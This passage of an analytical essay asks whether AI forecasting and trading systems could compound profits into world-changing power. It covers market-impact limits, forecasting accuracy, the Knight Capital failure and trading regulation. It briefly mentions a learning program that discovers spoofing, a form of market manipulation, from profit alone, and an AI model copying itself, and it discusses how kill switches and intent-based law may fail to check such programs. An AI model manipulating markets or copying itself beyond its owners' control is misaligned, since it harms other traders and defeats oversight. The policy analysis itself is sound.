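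Suppose investors trade $1 billion of this share a day, and the firm's predictor correctly predicts a 0.5 per cent rise. The firm's buying pushes up the price, so it pays hardly any extra for the first shares and the most for the last. Under the square-root rule, the average extra it pays per share is two-thirds of the final price move. The table ignores fees and assumes that the firm can later sell at the predicted price.

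| Order | How far it moves the price | Average extra cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $37,000 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | 0.33% | $104,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | 0.42% | $78,000 |
| $250 million | 1.00% | 0.67% | −$417,000 |

The firm earns the most from this forecast with a $62.5 million order, so having $10 billion would not increase its profit. Once it is placing the best-sized order in every market where it has an advantage, its profits stop compounding. It can keep earning the same amount each year, but it cannot earn more by trading with the extra capital.

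Better forecasts raise this ceiling steeply. If the predictor correctly expected a rise of 1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large. A rich trading firm therefore has much more reason to spend its profits on data, computing power and research than on larger bets. This supports part of the argument about reinvestment, but it also means that growth depends on further improvements in accuracy, which more spending may not produce.

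### How quickly rivals catch up

An advantage also shrinks when others have it. Stanford's business school describes an experiment in which an AI analyst managed funds in a simulation of 30 years of market history. It changed about half of its holdings every quarter and increased returns sixfold. But the simulation compared one modern analyst with past investors who had nothing like it. If every fund had used the same AI, they would all have tried to buy the same shares, and prices would have risen before most of them could profit.

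Forecasting methods seem fairly easy to copy at present. Seven of the ten best bot makers in Metaculus's spring tournament were hobbyists, and the ten best bots scored too closely to show which was best. Anyone can rent the models that most of these bots use. FutureSearch put the cost of analysing the whole S&P 500 at $10,000 or more, for work that would take human analysts at least 1,000 hours. Anyone who copies the idea would make the same large saving.

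Earlier funds that chose shares by machine learning had little lasting advantage. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* summarises a study in which these funds' returns were indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of 26 months. They beat funds run by people, but mainly because they traded less, which lowered their costs. A firm with private data or an unreleased model could keep an advantage for longer, and the most successful firms have good reason not to publish their results. Public evidence may therefore understate what the best trading systems earn.

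### How predictable the world is

Forecasts may also have limited room to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to forecast elections little better than trained people do. They think such events have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no forecaster could remove, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and film revenues. He argues that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, with salary caps and rules that help weak teams recruit. On the sports questions, the market's Brier score was about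 0.04 better than always guessing 50 per cent. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat that baseline by 0.13.

Alexander then estimates the upper limit of AI forecasting by analogy, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, claims to have improved on earlier superforecasters, it will reach 65. If people are as far from perfect forecasting as grandmasters are from perfect chess, AI could reach 85. Alexander estimates that when a market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, AIs with these three scores would give it 54, 56 and 62 per cent on average.

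Alexander admits that these figures rest on rough calculations. The chess comparison seems the weakest, because chess lacks the luck and hidden information that Narayanan and Kapoor think limit forecasting. The summer 2026 results fit both views, since the bots had matched the professionals but not clearly passed them.

The dispute matters less for profits than it may seem. Suppose that every market stands at 50 per cent and that a well-calibrated forecaster assigns an average probability of 54 per cent to the outcomes that occur. If it bet by Kelly's rule without moving prices, its capital would grow by about 4 per cent per bet, or a thousandfold in about 170 bets. At 62 per cent, this would take about 55 bets. Even at Alexander's lowest estimate, a small bettor would therefore get rich quickly, and the size of the market would stop its growth long before irreducible error did.

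### Whether trading profits could transform the world

The arithmetic mostly supports critics who doubt that a trading system could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose the firm could make the $104,000 trade from the table in 500 large companies on each of 250 trading days. It would have to foresee a quarter of an ordinary day's price movement in every company, which would be extraordinary. It would then make about $13 billion a year, roughly one ten-thousandth of the world's output. That is still enough to buy a supplier and cut its production, or to pay for a great deal of lobbying, so a trading firm could do serious harm in one industry without coming close to controlling an economy.

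The reply to these critics is that further investment in AI could look profitable at every point until a catastrophe. This could happen even without trading profits on that scale. A firm with $13 billion a year could spend much of it on improving its AI, and the AI might then do more than trade. The concern is reasonable, but trading's role in it is to fund dangerous AI, which any other profitable business could also do.

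The critics are also right that starting a company can pay better than trading. The square-root rule does not apply to sales of a new drug, and a successful drug creates wealth instead of taking it from other traders. The owner of a trading program can start such a company even if the program cannot. If prediction leads to enormous power, it will probably be by helping someone choose what to build, buy or research.

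These choices need a harder kind of forecast. To decide whether to buy a supplier, the firm has to predict what would happen if it did and if it did not. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters.

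Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a firm about the effects of its choices. Companies that buy their suppliers may be more profitable afterwards only because successful companies make more acquisitions, in which case buying a supplier would not help a struggling firm. AI forecasters could compare many combinations of circumstances to separate cause from correlation, but nobody has studied how well this works. For now, the evidence that AI matches experts applies to ordinary questions, and is much weaker for forecasts that would turn the firm's predictor into a planner.

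Writers on AI have used a hedge fund to illustrate how quickly a small newcomer could overtake a rich institution. Suppose an employee leaves a trillion-dollar fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth as much. If the employee's money doubles every year relative to the fund's, which is extremely fast, catching up takes about 13 years. If the employee earns 10 per cent a year and the fund earns 5, catching up takes nearly 200 years.

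Much of a hedge fund's value lies in its trading strategies. An employee who knows them may leave with knowledge worth around a tenth of the fund, and can sell it to a rival or use it to attract investors. The same would be true of someone who copied an advanced AI model, or of a model that copied itself. A new trading firm could then become important without spending years compounding its profits, because investors would supply the capital.

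The objection is that a secret loses value when others learn it. Two firms that sell the same product may undercut each other until hardly any profit remains, and two that trade on the same forecast move the price against each other. Knowledge can therefore help a newcomer catch up quickly while reducing the profit available. The loss is probably severe in trading, where others can exploit the same forecast within seconds. It would be smaller for an AI model that could do many kinds of work.

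### What the law prevents

Regulators require several safeguards for automated trading, most of them designed to prevent accidents. The standard example of such an accident is Knight Capital's loss in 2012. In the days before 1 August, the firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, and on the eighth server that setting switched the old function on again. The function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through.

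Knight's staff did not know the cause, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. The loss of about $440 million nearly bankrupted Knight, and it merged with a rival the following year.

American rules already required brokers to check orders automatically and block those that exceeded preset limits. Knight had no automatic control that stopped its orders when its total exposure grew too large, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million. European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Position limits cap how many contracts a speculator may hold in some markets, such as wheat and crude oil futures.

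These safeguards work best against sudden failures. A kill switch helps only if someone uses it, and the owner of a program that makes a steady profit has no reason to. Position limits restrict a firm's share of one market but not its total wealth, so a firm could still grow by trading in thousands of markets. Competition authorities might block the firm from buying a major supplier, but they would judge the purchase by its effect on the industry and might never ask what software recommended it.

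Manipulation law deals more directly with influence, but it often depends on intent. In American law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it. At Coscia's trial in the United States in 2015, the programmer who had written his software testified for the prosecution that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. When a program discovers spoofing from profit alone, as Byrd's did, no programmer can give such testimony. The program's owner may have asked only for good returns, and a court cannot easily attribute intent to the program.

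European Union law partly avoids this difficulty because it also prohibits orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. Regulators must still distinguish these orders from the enormous number that traders cancel for ordinary reasons. American regulators can also punish a firm for poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to deceive, as they did with Knight. For learning programs, placing such duties on the owner seems more promising than trying to prove intent, because the owner chose the reward and can test what the program learned from it.

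### What would settle the question

A fair contest would settle how accurate AI forecasters are. Superforecasters in their usual teams and the best AI systems would answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information, and the organisers would record the market price at each forecast. Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to take part in such a contest. If AI stays level with the best people for two more years while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. If Alexander is right, AI will pull clearly ahead.

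Only results from trading real money can show whether profits stall. FutureSearch's stock portfolio would need about five and a half years at its August rate of unexplained return to make luck an unlikely explanation. Making many independent bets would shorten that time. The most useful measurement would be how a fund's yearly profit changes as its capital grows. If profit levels off at a few hundred million dollars, as the ceilings suggest it might, trading alone will not make a firm powerful enough to change the world. If profit keeps rising in proportion to capital after rivals have adopted similar systems, the case for runaway growth will be much stronger.

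The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test conditional forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see the difference it makes. An AI system that predicted those differences as accurately as it predicts ordinary outcomes would have much of what a planner needs, at least in a simulated world.
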